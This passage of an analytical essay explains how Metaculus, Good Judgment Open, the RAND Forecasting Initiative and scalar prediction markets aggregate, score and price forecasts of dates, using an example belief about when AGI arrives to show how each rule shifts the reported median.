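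Metaculus' rankings do little to offset this. When Metaculus launched the Baseline Accuracy ranking, it described it as the sum of a user's Baseline scores, so a user earns far more from several short questions than from one very long one. Peer Accuracy averages a user's Peer scores and counts missing questions as 0 until she has 40. A long question can even lower a good forecaster's rank. If she averages +20 on 40 questions and does equally well on the AGI question until it resolves in 2033, her Peer score on that question is +1.6, and her average drops to 19.6.

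Metaculus recognised that the average might discourage strategic users from joining some questions, and suggested weighting each score by how long the user's forecast had stood. It also proposed ranking people by a single early forecast. Its FAQ now describes a measure like this, the spot score, which uses only the forecast standing at one moment, normally when Metaculus reveals the community prediction. A spot score isn't diluted over 73 years, though forecasters still have to wait for the answer.

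The weak incentive probably affects the median more than any of the limits on bins. Date forecasts go out of date even without news, because years pass without the event. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2028 and the holder of the example belief has learned nothing else, she should remove the 10% she had placed on 2027 and scale up the rest. This moves her median from January 2033 to October 2034. By the start of 2030, the same correction moves it to April 2038. If she leaves her original forecast in place, her median is then more than five years too early, but on the 73-year question she loses only about a quarter of a point a year from 2030 on. By comparison, the minimum density and the bins together had moved her median by two months.

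## How Metaculus combines many distributions into one

A forecaster who never returns to a question leaves an outdated distribution behind, and the community prediction pools it with everyone else's. Metaculus limits the damage by giving newer forecasts more weight. On a question about a date or a quantity, it calculates the community prediction in five steps:

1. It keeps each user's latest forecast and leaves out bots and withdrawn forecasts.
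2. It numbers the forecasts from the oldest (1) to the newest (N).
3. It gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n.
4. At each point along the axis, it takes the weighted average of the users' CDFs.
5. It shows the median of the resulting distribution as the headline figure.

In symbols,

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + w_N F_N(x), where wₙ = e^√n / (e^√1 + e^√2 + … + e^√N)

This is a linear pool with unequal weights. Step 4 is easy to misread because Metaculus often describes the community prediction more loosely. Its FAQ introduces the prediction as based on "the median of user forecasts weighted by recency". That fits yes/no questions, where Metaculus takes a weighted median of the users' probabilities. For distributions, Metaculus averages first and takes a median only at the end. The FAQ calls this average a "weighted aggregate" and distinguishes it from a median in a passage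 on groups of questions. Metaculus already used this method in 2022, when the monkeypox figure discussed in *Metaculus and medians* was the median of an aggregate distribution whose tails users could also see. It is unclear whether Metaculus ever used another rule for dates.

### The weights for 100 forecasters

With equal weights, each of 100 forecasters would have 1%. The formula gives this instead:

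| Forecast | n | Its weight | Weight of this and all newer forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 100 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 10th newest | 91 | 3.4% | 43% |
| 12th newest | 89 | 3.1% | 50% |
| 20th newest | 81 | 2.0% | 69% |
| 50th newest | 51 | 0.3% | 96% |
| Oldest | 1 | 0.0007% | 100% |

With 100 forecasters, the 12 newest forecasts have as much total weight as the other 88. By a common measure of concentration (one divided by the sum of the squared weights), the pool is equivalent to about 34 equally weighted forecasters. Because of the square root in the exponent, the number of newest forecasts that hold half of the weight grows much more slowly than the number of forecasters, and is 42 when there are 1,000 forecasters.

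The weights help with the problem of stale forecasts from the end of the previous section. Suppose that 100 people enter the example belief on 1 January 2027, that AGI has not arrived by the start of 2030, and that 20 of them then remove the probability on the three years that have passed. Those 20 forecasts now each have a median of April 2038, while the other 80 still have a median of January 2033. The combined median would be May 2034 with equal weights, but it is January 2037 with Metaculus' weights, so updates from a fifth of the forecasters make most of the correction. About 9% of the combined probability would still lie on dates before 2030. Probability on past dates in a Metaculus graph can be a sign of stale forecasts.

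The weights depend only on the order in which forecasts were made, not on their dates. If nobody forecasts on a question for three years, every forecast keeps its weight, even though the newest is three years old. The formula therefore works well on busy questions but does little to reduce the influence of old forecasts on neglected ones.

It also gives more influence to a user who updates often. If one of 100 forecasters updates every day, her forecast is nearly always the newest and holds about 5.4% of the weight. If she is certain that AGI will never arrive and the other 99 hold the example belief, she moves the median from January 2033 to January 2034. With equal weights, she would move it by about two months.

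### Averaging CDFs or taking their median

For example, one forecaster might spread her probability evenly from 2027 to 2031, so her median is 2029, while another spreads his evenly from 2030 to 2060, so his median is 2045. The formula gives the newer of the two forecasts 60% of the weight and the older one 40%. For this example, the table compares Metaculus' rule with the alternative of taking the weighted median of the two CDFs at every date.

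| | Late forecaster is newer | Early forecaster is newer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of CDFs: median | February 2035 | April 2030 |
| Average of CDFs: 90% quantile | January 2055 | June 2052 |
| Median of CDFs: median | January 2045 | January 2029 |
| Median of CDFs: 90% quantile | January 2057 | August 2030 |

The weighted median returns the newer forecast, because that forecast has more than half of the weight at every date. The result would therefore swing by 16 years depending on who answered last. Averaging keeps part of both forecasts, so the probability that the forecaster who expects a later date puts on the 2050s stays in the upper tail even when he has only 40% of the weight.

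The median of the combined distribution isn't especially stable, though. When the late forecaster is newer, the median falls where the combined density is only 2% per year, so moving one percentage point of probability from the early side to the late side shifts it by half a year. When a crowd is split between "very soon" and "much later", few members would name the median as their own forecast, and it can move by years when a handful of people update.

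In a larger crowd, the rule matters most for the tail. Suppose forecasters with 60% of the weight put a 0.1% chance on an event happening after 2100, and the rest put 30% on it. A date question averages their forecasts, so the community prediction would show a 12% chance that the event happens after 2100. If Metaculus also asked the same people the yes/no question "Will it happen before 2100?", it would take the median of their answers and show about 99.9%, rather than the 88% implied by the date question, even though every forecaster had answered consistently. Metaculus has both formats, and the FAQ's own example of a question group asks whether X will happen by 2025, by 2026 and by 2027. Forecasters can skip parts of a group, so different people may answer each part, and the displayed chance for an earlier deadline could even be higher than the chance for a later one. This cannot happen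 on a date question, because each forecaster's cumulative probability never falls over time, so the average never falls either.

### Which forecasts count

Metaculus also withdraws forecasts automatically, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. A forecast lasts about five weeks on a question that is open for a year, and more than seven years on one that runs from 2027 to 2100. If a user entered the example belief on the opening day of the longer question, her forecast would lapse in April 2034, more than a year after her median date. By then, 54% of her probability would be on past dates. Because the default period grows with the question's lifetime, it is least useful on questions about distant events.

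Withdrawing old forecasts shifts more weight to the newest ones. If the oldest 50 of 100 forecasts lapse, they take only 3.7% of the weight with them. But Metaculus then renumbers the remaining 50 from 1 to 50, which makes the weights fall more steeply from newest to oldest, and the share of the 12 newest rises from 50% to 65%. A question that people rarely revisit can therefore end up with a forecast from a few regulars, who may know the subject better than those who left or may simply feel most strongly about it.

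A new question has a similar problem, because the newest of five forecasters has 32% of the weight. Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts do not anchor later ones. There may not be much copying to prevent, since *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* found little evidence that Metaculus users herd, though its data came from yes/no questions. On a question that stays open for decades, hiding the prediction at the start can't help much, because nearly all later forecasters will have seen it before entering their own.

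Metaculus leaves bots out, with good reason, because its weights favor newer forecasts. If ten bots updated every hour on a question with 90 human forecasters, they would always be the ten newest and hold 43% of the weight. However, excluding bots may be starting to make the combined forecast less accurate. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of eleven analyses, bots came close to the accuracy of the community prediction on Metaculus questions, though they still trailed Metaculus' professional forecasters. The overview also cites ForecastBench, an independent benchmark of forecasting ability, where the median member of the public ranked 22nd in October 2025, down from second a year earlier, when only superforecasters (people with exceptional records) ranked higher. A pool that gave each bot a small fixed weight might do better than either group alone, but it would need a different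 weighting rule from e^√n.

### The Metaculus Prediction

For years, Metaculus also published a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which stayed hidden until a question closed. It gave more weight to users with good records and then extremised the forecast, pushing it further from 50%, for instance from 70% to 78%. The usual argument for extremising is that forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, so their pooled forecast should be more confident than any one of theirs. Metaculus deprecated this aggregate in November 2024.

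*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* compared the community prediction on yes/no questions with forecasts pooled from a small group of accomplished Metaculus users, and the community prediction did better. Extremising makes a forecast more confident, so it does harm unless the forecast was too cautious to begin with. On a date question, it narrows the distribution and cuts probability from the tails.

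### How accurate the continuous forecasts have been

The most direct evidence comes from a 2023 study in which Metaculus staff scored forecasts on the platform's resolved questions about AI. The study covered 64 yes/no questions, with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users, and 88 questions about dates or quantities, with 13,683 forecasts by 1,114 users. The staff scored each aggregate throughout a question's life and averaged the scores over time.

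For dates and quantities they used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole CDF with the outcome. At every point x along the axis, which runs from 0 to 1, the CDF gives the probability that the answer will be at or below x. The CRPS is the average Brier score of these yes/no forecasts, and lower is better. A flat distribution gets 0.083 if the answer falls in the middle of the axis and 0.333 if it falls at either end.

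| | Yes/no questions (Brier score) | Dates and quantities (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The uninformed forecast is 50% for a yes/no question and a flat distribution for other questions. Metaculus resampled the 88 questions and found a less than 0.1% chance that luck alone would make the community prediction as bad as the flat forecast.

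Metaculus concluded that forecasters did considerably better on continuous questions than on yes/no ones. The raw scores do not show this, because a CRPS includes many easy thresholds far from the answer, and even a flat forecast scores 0.172. Measured against uninformed forecasts, the community prediction cut the error by 44% on continuous questions and by 17% on yes/no questions. But a flat forecast is easy to beat. If a question writer runs an axis to 2100 for something that everyone expects within a few years, the crowd will beat the flat forecast without knowing much. It would have been more informative to also compare the crowd with a simple extrapolation or a single informed forecaster.

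The CRPS is also not very sensitive to tails. On the linear axis from 2027 to 2100, if the event hasn't happened by the end, the example belief, with 10% after 2100, gets a CRPS of 0.62. A version that spreads that 10% over the earlier dates gets 0.76, although it gave no probability to what happened. The gap between their logarithmic scores is far larger.

In the comments under the study, a reader noted that the two aggregates also differed on the log score, at 0.97 and 0.84. A co-author replied that higher is better, so the community prediction was ahead on both measures. The gap was wider on the log score because it penalises overconfidence more harshly. On the worst of the AI questions, the crowd's distribution was too narrow, and extremising narrowed it further. Averaging CDFs tends to widen a distribution, but it did not widen it enough on these questions, which is an important caveat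 for date forecasts.

The 88 questions can't include any whose answer lies decades away. The timing questions that have already resolved are also probably those where the event came soon or the range was short, which makes forecasters who expect things early look more accurate. Metaculus warned that a good record across all AI questions does not guarantee accuracy on any one of them, such as the date of AGI. A commenter asked for the data and analysis so that outsiders could check the work, since Metaculus had an obvious interest in the result. The author pointed to the API and offered to share the code.

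There is less later evidence for dates and quantities. Metaculus's Scores FAQ gives a median Baseline score of +14 on continuous questions and +17 on yes/no questions. By the formula in the previous section, a score of +14 means the density at the answer was about a third higher than the nearly flat baseline. But these figures seem to describe users' scores rather than the community prediction, and Metaculus scaled the two types to have similar averages, so we can't tell from them which type people forecast better. The 2026 comparisons between bots and the crowd don't report continuous questions separately. The main reason to trust the crowd's date distributions is therefore still the 2023 study. It is reasonable evidence for the middle of a distribution over a few years, but weak evidence for a tail that reaches past 2050.

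### Whether the headline should be a median

Even with the right distribution, Metaculus has to choose which number to put at the top of the page. *Metaculus and medians* objects to using the median, citing a monkeypox forecast in which the aggregate gave a 10% chance of at least 4.95 million infections, about twenty times the headline median. The mean was seven times the median when calculated up to the 95th percentile, and 4.7 million, or nearly nineteen times the median, when calculated up to the 99th. Predicted deaths showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a median of 541 and a mean of about 2,316.

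The blogger also gave the best argument for the median. If a few per cent of users enter absurd answers, they will pull the mean towards them. If 4% of the crowd predicts a hundred times as much of something as everyone else, the mean is about five times as high as it would be without them. Now suppose that, on a date question, 96% of the weight belongs to people with the example belief and the other 4% to people who are certain that the event will never happen. The median moves by about nine months, to September 2033, while the mean moves by 35 years if "never" counts as the year 3000.

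The median limits these users' influence on the headline, but they still affect the aggregate distribution because Metaculus averages the CDFs. The same 4% of users raise the probability that AGI arrives after 2100 from 10% to 13.6% and push the 80% quantile from 2050 to 2066. The upper quantiles, which a reader might use to learn how late AGI could be, are therefore less resistant to outliers than the headline.

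The blogger's deeper complaint is that each person gets one vote. He quotes a friend who was confident that Tether, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, would not collapse in 2021. The friend could have sold heavily in a market but had no way to do so on Metaculus. An outlier who is bluffing looks the same in the pool as one who knows something, whereas in a market the bluffer would lose money. The blogger therefore favours the scoring used in ordinary trading, where people buy or sell at a posted number and gain or lose in proportion to how far off it was.

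Publishing the mean of the existing distributions would not solve this. Nearly two thirds of the 4.7 million comes from the top 5% of the distribution, and the blogger doubts that even a quarter of the users had considered whether that figure was too high or too low. Metaculus' minimum density also inflates the mean on a logarithmic axis. On the COVID-19 question in the previous section, which ran from 200 to 100 million deaths, the uniform 1% adds about 76,000 deaths. If a forecaster was sure that fewer than 1,000 people would die, her published mean would be more than 76 times her highest estimate.

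The blogger suggested showing means next to medians on every logarithmic question, so that forecasters would see what their tails imply and readers could pick the figure they need. This seems sensible for infections or deaths. For AGI, a more useful second number would be the probability that it has not arrived by the end of the range. Metaculus already calculates this probability, and it requires no assumption about the case where AGI never arrives.

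## Questions with preset answer ranges on Good Judgment Open and INFER

Some forecasting sites ask for the probability that the answer falls in each of a few ranges, instead of asking for a full curve. The question writer divides the possible dates or values into ordered ranges, and each forecaster spreads 100% over them. Good Judgment Open (GJ Open), a public site that grew out of a research project on crowd forecasting, uses this format, and so did INFER, a US programme that collected forecasts for policymakers. Han and Budescu (2019) note in *A universal method for evaluating the quality of aggregators* that the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia have used a similar method to survey economists about inflation and growth.

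Preset ranges save time, and people may find them easier than choosing a range themselves. Han and Budescu cite a 1999 comparison that measured overconfidence of 45% when people stated ranges they were 90% sure of, but only 5% when they gave probabilities for stated events. A 2007 study with a tighter design found no difference between the two formats, so the advantage is uncertain.

### The example belief in four ranges

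GJ Open has asked date questions with answer ranges of about half a year. Its question about Nvidia's data-centre revenue, for instance, grouped the company's fiscal quarters in pairs, so one answer covered roughly February to July 2026. For an event as uncertain as the arrival of AGI, a question writer might choose the ranges in this table.

| Range | Example belief | Probability by the end of the range |
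|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028–2029 | 20% | 30% |
| 2030–2034 | 25.7% | 55.7% |
| 2035 or later | 44.3% | 100% |

The forecaster can enter all four numbers exactly, but they don't determine her median. They show only that it lies between 2030 and 2035. To get a date, a reader has to assume that the probability is spread evenly within the range:

median = start of range + width × (50% − probability before the range) / probability in the range

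This gives 2030 + 5 × (50 − 30)/25.7 = 2033.9, almost eleven months later than her true median of January 2033. The estimate is late because the straight line spreads her probability evenly across the range, while more of it falls in the early part. If the writer had set the range to 2030–2039, the same method would have given 2035, two years too late.

Forecasters can't assign separate probabilities to dates within the last range. Like an open bound on Metaculus, this range also covers the possibility that the event never happens. The example belief's upper quartile (2045) and 80% quantile (2050) both fall in it.

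### How the sites form the crowd forecast

GJ Open displays the mean of the most recent 40% of current forecasts, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. With 100 forecasters, each of the 40 newest forecasts therefore has a weight of 2.5%, and the other 60 have no weight. The mean for each range is a linear pool, and the means across all ranges always add up to 100%.

Until 19 August 2022, GJ Open used the median of those forecasts instead. The medians for each range don't always add up to 100%. If three forecasters assign 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60 to three ranges, the median for every range is 30% and the total is 90%. A site then has to rescale each figure to 33.3%. Medians also erase minority views about the tails, as they do on Metaculus' yes/no questions. Questions that GJ Open resolved before the change still show medians, so old and new consensus graphs aren't directly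 comparable.

INFER's successor, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, used a simpler rule. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in September 2024, the crowd forecast was at first the plain mean of all individual forecasts, and the organisers planned to give more weight later to people with the best track records. The initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) gave this plan some support, reporting that a group of 50 top performers selected by the organisers consistently beat the crowd during 2024.

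The rules differ most when forecasts go out of date. In the previous section's scenario, 100 people enter the example belief at the start of 2027, AGI has not arrived by the start of 2030, and 20 of the 100 then update. The table shows the combined forecast each rule would produce from these same entries.

| Rule | Probability left on dates before 2030 | Combined median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: newer forecasts weigh more | 9% | January 2037 |
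| GJ Open: mean of the newest 40% | 15% | in "2035 or later" |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative: mean of all | 24% | August 2034 |

The plain mean lags furthest behind the people who updated, whose median is April 2038, because the 80 old forecasts keep their full weight. When an answer range becomes impossible, GJ Open leaves it open and only encourages forecasters to move their probability to other ranges. It also doesn't let them delete a forecast or withdraw from a question, because some would do so to escape a bad score. An abandoned forecast stops counting only when enough newer ones push it out of the most recent 40%.

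*Kairosis* (Hassoun, MacKay and Powell, 2025) describes two proposals for harsher cuts, either using only the newest 20% of forecasts or discounting older ones exponentially. In the example, the 20% rule would remove every outdated forecast. The paper's own method estimates when the crowd's opinion last shifted and gives little weight to earlier forecasts. It outperformed standard methods on 650 Metaculus questions, but these were questions about the probability of a single event.

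### From INFER to the RAND Forecasting Initiative

INFER succeeded Foretell, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security ran INFER with the software company Cultivate Labs from 2022, with seed funding from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). The research organisation RAND and Cultivate Labs rebranded it in February 2024, and RAND launched it as the RAND Forecasting Initiative that September.

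The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since ended, and its site is now a read-only archive. RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026), a staff announcement from March, still listed the initiative, so it probably closed after that. The archive records 3,433 forecasters and 409 published questions, of which 298 received scores.

In *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a US or a non-US organisation would train an AI model with at least 10²⁷ computing operations before June 2027. Both answers could come true, so their probabilities did not have to add up to 100%, as those of ordered ranges do. The question was due to close after the programme had ended. A question about an arrival date decades away depends even more on its host surviving, and forecasters who doubt it will survive have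 less reason to take care over the later ranges.

### Scoring ordered ranges

Both sites grade forecasts with the Brier score. GJ Open calculates it by squaring the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome for each answer, then adding up the squares. The outcome is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one.

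This score ignores the order of the ranges. If AGI arrives in 2032, a forecaster who put 100% on 2028–2029 and one who put 100% on "before 2028" both score 2, although one of them was much closer. GJ Open therefore uses what it calls an "ordered categorical scoring rule" for ordered ranges. The rule has three steps:

1. Cut the list of ranges in two at each boundary. Four ranges have three boundaries, here 2028, 2030 and 2035.
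2. Add up the probability on each side of the cut and calculate the Brier score of the resulting two-way forecast.
3. Average the scores of all the cuts.

For four ranges, the formula is

score = [2(F₁ − o₁)² + 2(F₂ − o₂)² + 2(F₃ − o₃)²] / 3

where F is the forecaster's cumulative probability at a boundary and o is 1 if the event happened before that boundary and 0 if it did not. The factor of 2 is there because the same error appears on both sides of the cut.

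Suppose someone enters the example belief and AGI arrives in 2032. She gave 10% to arrival before 2028, which didn't happen, so that forecast scores 2 × 0.10² = 0.02. She gave 30% to arrival before 2030, which also didn't happen, so that scores 0.18. She gave 55.7% to arrival before 2035, which did happen, so that scores 2 × 0.443² = 0.39. Her average is 0.20. The forecaster who was certain of 2028–2029 got one of the three forecasts completely wrong and scores 0.67, and the one who was certain of "before 2028" got two completely wrong and scores 1.33.

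| AGI arrives | Example belief, ordinary Brier score | Example belief, ordered score |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| 2028–2029 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| 2030–2034 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2035 or later | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Under the ordered rule, she gets her best score if AGI arrives in 2030–2034, even though she thought "2035 or later" much more likely. This is because nearly all her probability is in that range or next to it. She still has no reason to misreport, because each two-way score is proper, so honest cumulative probabilities minimise her expected average score.

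The ordered rule measures distance in boundaries rather than years. Unlike the CRPS, which counts every possible threshold, it uses only those the question writer picked. An error of one range receives the same penalty whether the ranges cover two years or twenty, and a writer who adds several boundaries before 2030 gives early dates more weight in the score.

The score can't exceed 2, so a forecaster who gives 0% to the correct range gets a finite penalty, even without a minimum density. But a forecast of 1% scores almost the same as one of 0.01%, so forecasters have little reason to think hard about unlikely ranges.

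GJ Open scores forecasters for every day on which they have a standing forecast, then averages the daily scores. To rank people, it subtracts the average of the crowd's daily median score and multiplies the result by the share of days on which they had a forecast. Questions about whether something will happen by a certain date generally close as soon as the event happens. This seems to let forecasters improve their scores by exaggerating the chance that it happens early, a problem Metaculus solves with score truncation.

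Suppose the four-range question opens at the start of 2027 and would close at the start of 2035. Under the published rules, a forecaster with the example belief would get the best expected score by entering 31%, 34%, 17% and 17% in 2027. A reader would then infer a median of February 2029, almost four years before her true median. Few forecasters are likely to work this out, and there is no evidence of how many shift their forecasts earlier for this reason. The incentive doesn't arise on a short question with fixed quantity ranges, which stays open until the data appear.

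### An AI question whose answer fell in the last range

The archive includes a January 2022 question about the share of new AI PhDs living in the United States who would be Asian, Black or African American, Hispanic, or multiracial, according to Stanford University's next report. Forty-five people made 85 forecasts on this question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In Stanford University's 2022 AI Report, what percentage of new US resident* (2022).

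| Range (per cent) | Final crowd forecast |
|---|---|
| Less than 28 | 12% |
| 28 to 30 | 24% |
| Between 30 and 32 | 32% |
| 32 to 35 | 23% |
| More than 35 | 9%, the correct answer |

The crowd's ordinary Brier score comes to 1.06, and its ordered score would be 0.72. A forecaster who put 20% on each range would have done better on both, with 0.80 and 0.60. One question is little evidence of the crowd's skill, but this one shows how much depends on the ranges, since the crowd put 79% of its probability on a span of seven percentage points that the writer had divided into three ranges. Stanford's previous report had given the same statistic, so the writer and the forecasters may all have started from that report's figure. The archive lists the outcome only as "More than 35", so it doesn't show whether the crowd missed narrowly or by a lot.

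### Partition dependence

The ranges can also influence what people believe, or at least what they report. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people tend to spread their probabilities too evenly across whichever ranges they see, a bias known as partition dependence. They argue that people start by giving each range an equal probability, because they have no better starting point, and then adjust too little for what they know.

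Fox and Clemen ran five studies. Two showed the bias for separate events and for continuous quantities, which are the closest match to date questions. Two others showed that it shrinks as people know more about the subject, and the last found it even among leading experts in decision analysis. Fox and Clemen concluded that simpler explanations, such as that naming an event reminds people of it or that people find the categories ambiguous, could not fully account for the results.

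To illustrate how the bias could affect a date forecast, suppose a forecaster's answer gives three quarters of the weight to her real belief and one quarter to an equal split across the ranges. These weights are invented for the example. The table compares the four ranges above with a set that divides the later years more finely.

| | Four ranges, ending in "2035 or later" | Five ranges: before 2030, 2030–2034, 2035–2049, 2050–2099, 2100 or later |
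|---|---|---|
| Reported chance of arrival before 2030 (belief: 30%) | 35% | 27.5% |
| Reported chance of arrival in 2035 or later (belief: 44.3%) | 39.5% | 48.2% |
| Interpolated median (unbiased: 2033.9) | 2032.9 | 2034.6 |

The same belief produces medians 1.7 years apart in the two versions of the question. In the four-range version, the bias happens to cancel the interpolation error almost exactly, which leaves the median close to the true 2033, but this would not hold for another belief. Pooling doesn't remove the bias, because everyone sees the same ranges and errs in the same direction.

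Markets may not correct this bias, even though a trader who recognises it can profit from it. Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer, Fox and Thomas Langer tested whether they do in *How Psychological Framing Affects Economic Market Prices in the Lab and Field* (PNAS, 2013). They ran a two-hour laboratory market and then a field experiment lasting several weeks, in which people traded on basketball and football results, including the World Cup. In both, an outcome was priced higher when the experimenters split it into separate contracts than when they combined it into one.

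The researchers also found prices consistent with the bias in two existing markets, for contracts on economic statistics and for horse races. This evidence is weaker because nobody had assigned the ranges at random. Racecourse bettors are known to overvalue outsiders, for example, which would produce similar prices. The researchers argue that a different explanation might fit any one of the four studies, but no single alternative fits all four.

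The bias can survive trading because traders can't profit from it without risk. If the prices of all the ranges add up to $1, a trader can't gain by buying the whole set. She has to bet that particular ranges are overpriced, and she may be wrong. The same concern therefore applies to buckets on Manifold and to exchange contracts on ranges.

It is harder to say how strongly the bias affects GJ Open's forecasts, but in some cases its published figures put an upper limit on the effect. If part of a crowd's forecast is split equally among the ranges, every range must get at least its share of that part. GJ Open ran a question for *The Economist* with nine ranges, from less than $2.5 trillion to $7 trillion or more. The final forecast from 355 people gave 58% to a single range and, after rounding, 0% to the top one, so the equal split can have made up no more than about 4% of that forecast. On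 INFER's question about PhDs, the least likely range had 9%, so the equal split could have made up nearly half of the forecast.

*The Economist*'s question may be an easy case, since much of the uncertainty had probably gone by the final forecast. By contrast, Fox and Clemen would expect the preset ranges to matter most for questions like long-range AGI forecasts, where nobody has much relevant experience and the answer will not become clearer for years.

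A question writer can reduce this bias by choosing ranges that seem about equally likely. For the example belief, the ranges would be before mid-2029, mid-2029 to 2033, 2033 to 2045, and after 2045. Someone with that belief would report 25% for each range, so a pull towards equal shares would not change their forecast. But the writer has to guess the crowd's belief in advance, and anyone who disagrees with the guess is still pulled towards it. It may be better to show different ranges to different groups of forecasters and estimate the bias from any difference between their answers to the same underlying question.

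## Scalar markets with long and short tokens

Traders in a scalar market buy and sell two tokens instead of choosing between answer ranges. The long token's payout rises steadily with the date or value, and the short token's payout falls. The market therefore produces a single price, which converts into a single date. Under the example belief, that date is 2036.7 if the market covers 2027 to 2050 and 2044.2 if it covers 2027 to 2100, although the median is 2033 in both cases.

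### How the tokens pay

Whoever creates the market sets a lower and an upper bound and names an oracle, the person or program that will report the final value. A trader deposits one unit of collateral, say $1, and receives one long and one short token. She can sell either of them. When the oracle reports the value, the tokens pay

long payout = (value − lower bound) / (upper bound − lower bound)

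short payout = 1 − long payout

A value outside the range counts as the nearest bound, which is called clamping. *Scalar Markets*, documentation from the blockchain platform Seer, gives the example of eurozone inflation with a range of 0 to 10%. If inflation is 2%, the long token pays 0.2 and the short token pays 0.8. If prices fall, the short token pays the full 1, whether they fall by 0.1% or by 5%.

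The prices of a long token and a short token have to add up to about $1. Fook's *How Prediction Markets Work (Part 2)* explains that a trader can exchange one token of each kind for $1 at any time. If the long token costs $0.20 and the short token $0.75, a trader can buy both for $0.95 and redeem them for a five-cent profit. If they cost $1.05 together, a trader can deposit $1 to get one of each and sell both. The long price is therefore enough to describe the market, since the short price is about $1 minus the long price.

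### The price is a mean

Suppose a trader is risk-neutral, so she cares only about her average profit. If she buys a long token at price p, her expected profit is the expected payout minus p. She buys if the price is below her expected payout and sells if it is above, so her fair price is the expected payout itself. The date implied by a price is

implied date = lower bound + p × (upper bound − lower bound)

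and at the fair price this equals the mean of her distribution after clamping. The table works this out for the example belief, counting each arrival in years after the start of 2027.

| Arrival | Probability | Average years counted, range 2027–2050 | Average years counted, range 2027–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 30% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2030–2033 | 20% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2033–2040 | 20% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
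| 2040–2050 | 10% | 18 | 18 |
| 2050–2100 | 10% | 23 | 48 |
| Later or never | 10% | 23 | 73 |
| **Weighted average** | | 9.65 | 17.15 |
| **Price of the long token** | | 0.42 | 0.235 |
| **Implied date** | | 2036.7 | 2044.2 |

On the wider range, the last 10% of probability contributes 7.3 of the 17.15 years, more than the first 70% put together.

A long token can be worth buying even if the buyer will probably lose money on it. Zeitgeist's *Prediction Markets*, another platform's documentation, describes a market on Tesla's share price with a range of $1,000 to $1,200, and interprets buying the long token at $0.60 as a bet that the shares will reach at least $1,120. The buyer does break even at $1,120, but if she sees a 55% chance of $1,100 and a 45% chance of $1,200, the token is worth $0.725 to her despite a 55% chance of losing money. Under the example belief, the chance of a loss is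 even higher, at 74%, because someone who buys the long token at its fair price of $0.235 loses money unless the event comes after early 2044.

On a 23-year range, the short token pays 1/23 of a dollar for every year of the range that remains when the event happens. It is therefore equivalent to a bundle of small yes/no contracts, one for each date in the range, each paying if the event has happened by that date. The token's fair price is the average height of the CDF across the range, which is 0.58 for 2027 to 2050.

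Curves with different shapes can have the same average height. A trader who is certain that AGI will arrive in late February 2044 and one who holds the example belief would agree on a price of 0.235. Neither could profit from the other's mistake, even though the first thinks AGI can't arrive by 2030 and the second thinks there is a 30% chance that it will.

### How the range moves the implied date

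The next table keeps the lower bound at 2027 and varies only the upper bound. The last row assumes that the final 10% of the example belief lies after 2150 or on "never".

| Upper bound | Price of the long token | Implied date | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 0.66 | 2032.3 | 2033 |
| 2040 | 0.55 | 2034.2 | 2033 |
| 2050 | 0.42 | 2036.7 | 2033 |
| 2100 | 0.235 | 2044.2 | 2033 |
| 2150 | 0.18 | 2049.2 | 2033 |

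The market creator can move the implied date by 17 years by choosing a different range, even if nobody's beliefs change. A short range can give a date before the median, because clamping counts any later date as the upper bound. An upper bound near the end of 2036 would make the implied date equal the median, but only someone who already knew the distribution would know to choose it. The lower bound matters much less here. If the wide range started in 2030 instead of 2027, the implied date would be about five months later.

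A wide range also makes the price a less precise forecast. On the range to 2100, one cent represents about nine months, so a gap of four cents between the best buy and sell offers covers almost three years. On the range to 2050, the same gap covers about 11 months.

Much of the problem comes from the straight-line payout, which the software doesn't require. Many of these platforms use a token system written by Gnosis, a blockchain software company. According to Gnosis' *Reporting Scalar Markets*, the oracle reports only the ratio in which the two tokens share the collateral, so reporting 25 and 75 has the same effect as reporting 1 and 3. A market could therefore pay along a logarithmic axis. If that axis measured time from 2025, the example belief would imply 2033.7 on the range to 2050 and 2035.4 on the range to 2100, a gap of less than two years instead of seven and a half. The implied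 date would still not be the median, and traders would probably find the payout harder to understand.

### Paying for "never"

When an event may never happen, the simplest rule is to settle the market at its upper bound, here 2100, if the event hasn't happened by then. The long token then pays $1, and "never" counts as 2100. The prices above are based on this rule. Unless the event happens first, the market can't settle until 2100, which ties up traders' money for decades.

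Other rules produce other prices from the same belief on the same range.

| If the event hasn't happened by 2100 | Price of the long token | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| The long token pays $1 | 0.235 | 2044.2 |
| Each token pays $0.50 | 0.185 | 2040.5 |
| Traders get back what they paid | 0.150 | 2037.9 |

With a refund, nobody loses money if the event doesn't happen by 2100, so traders ignore that possibility and the price gives the mean date assuming the event happens by then. Refunds are hard to carry out with tokens that change hands many times, because the platform would need to know what each holder had paid.

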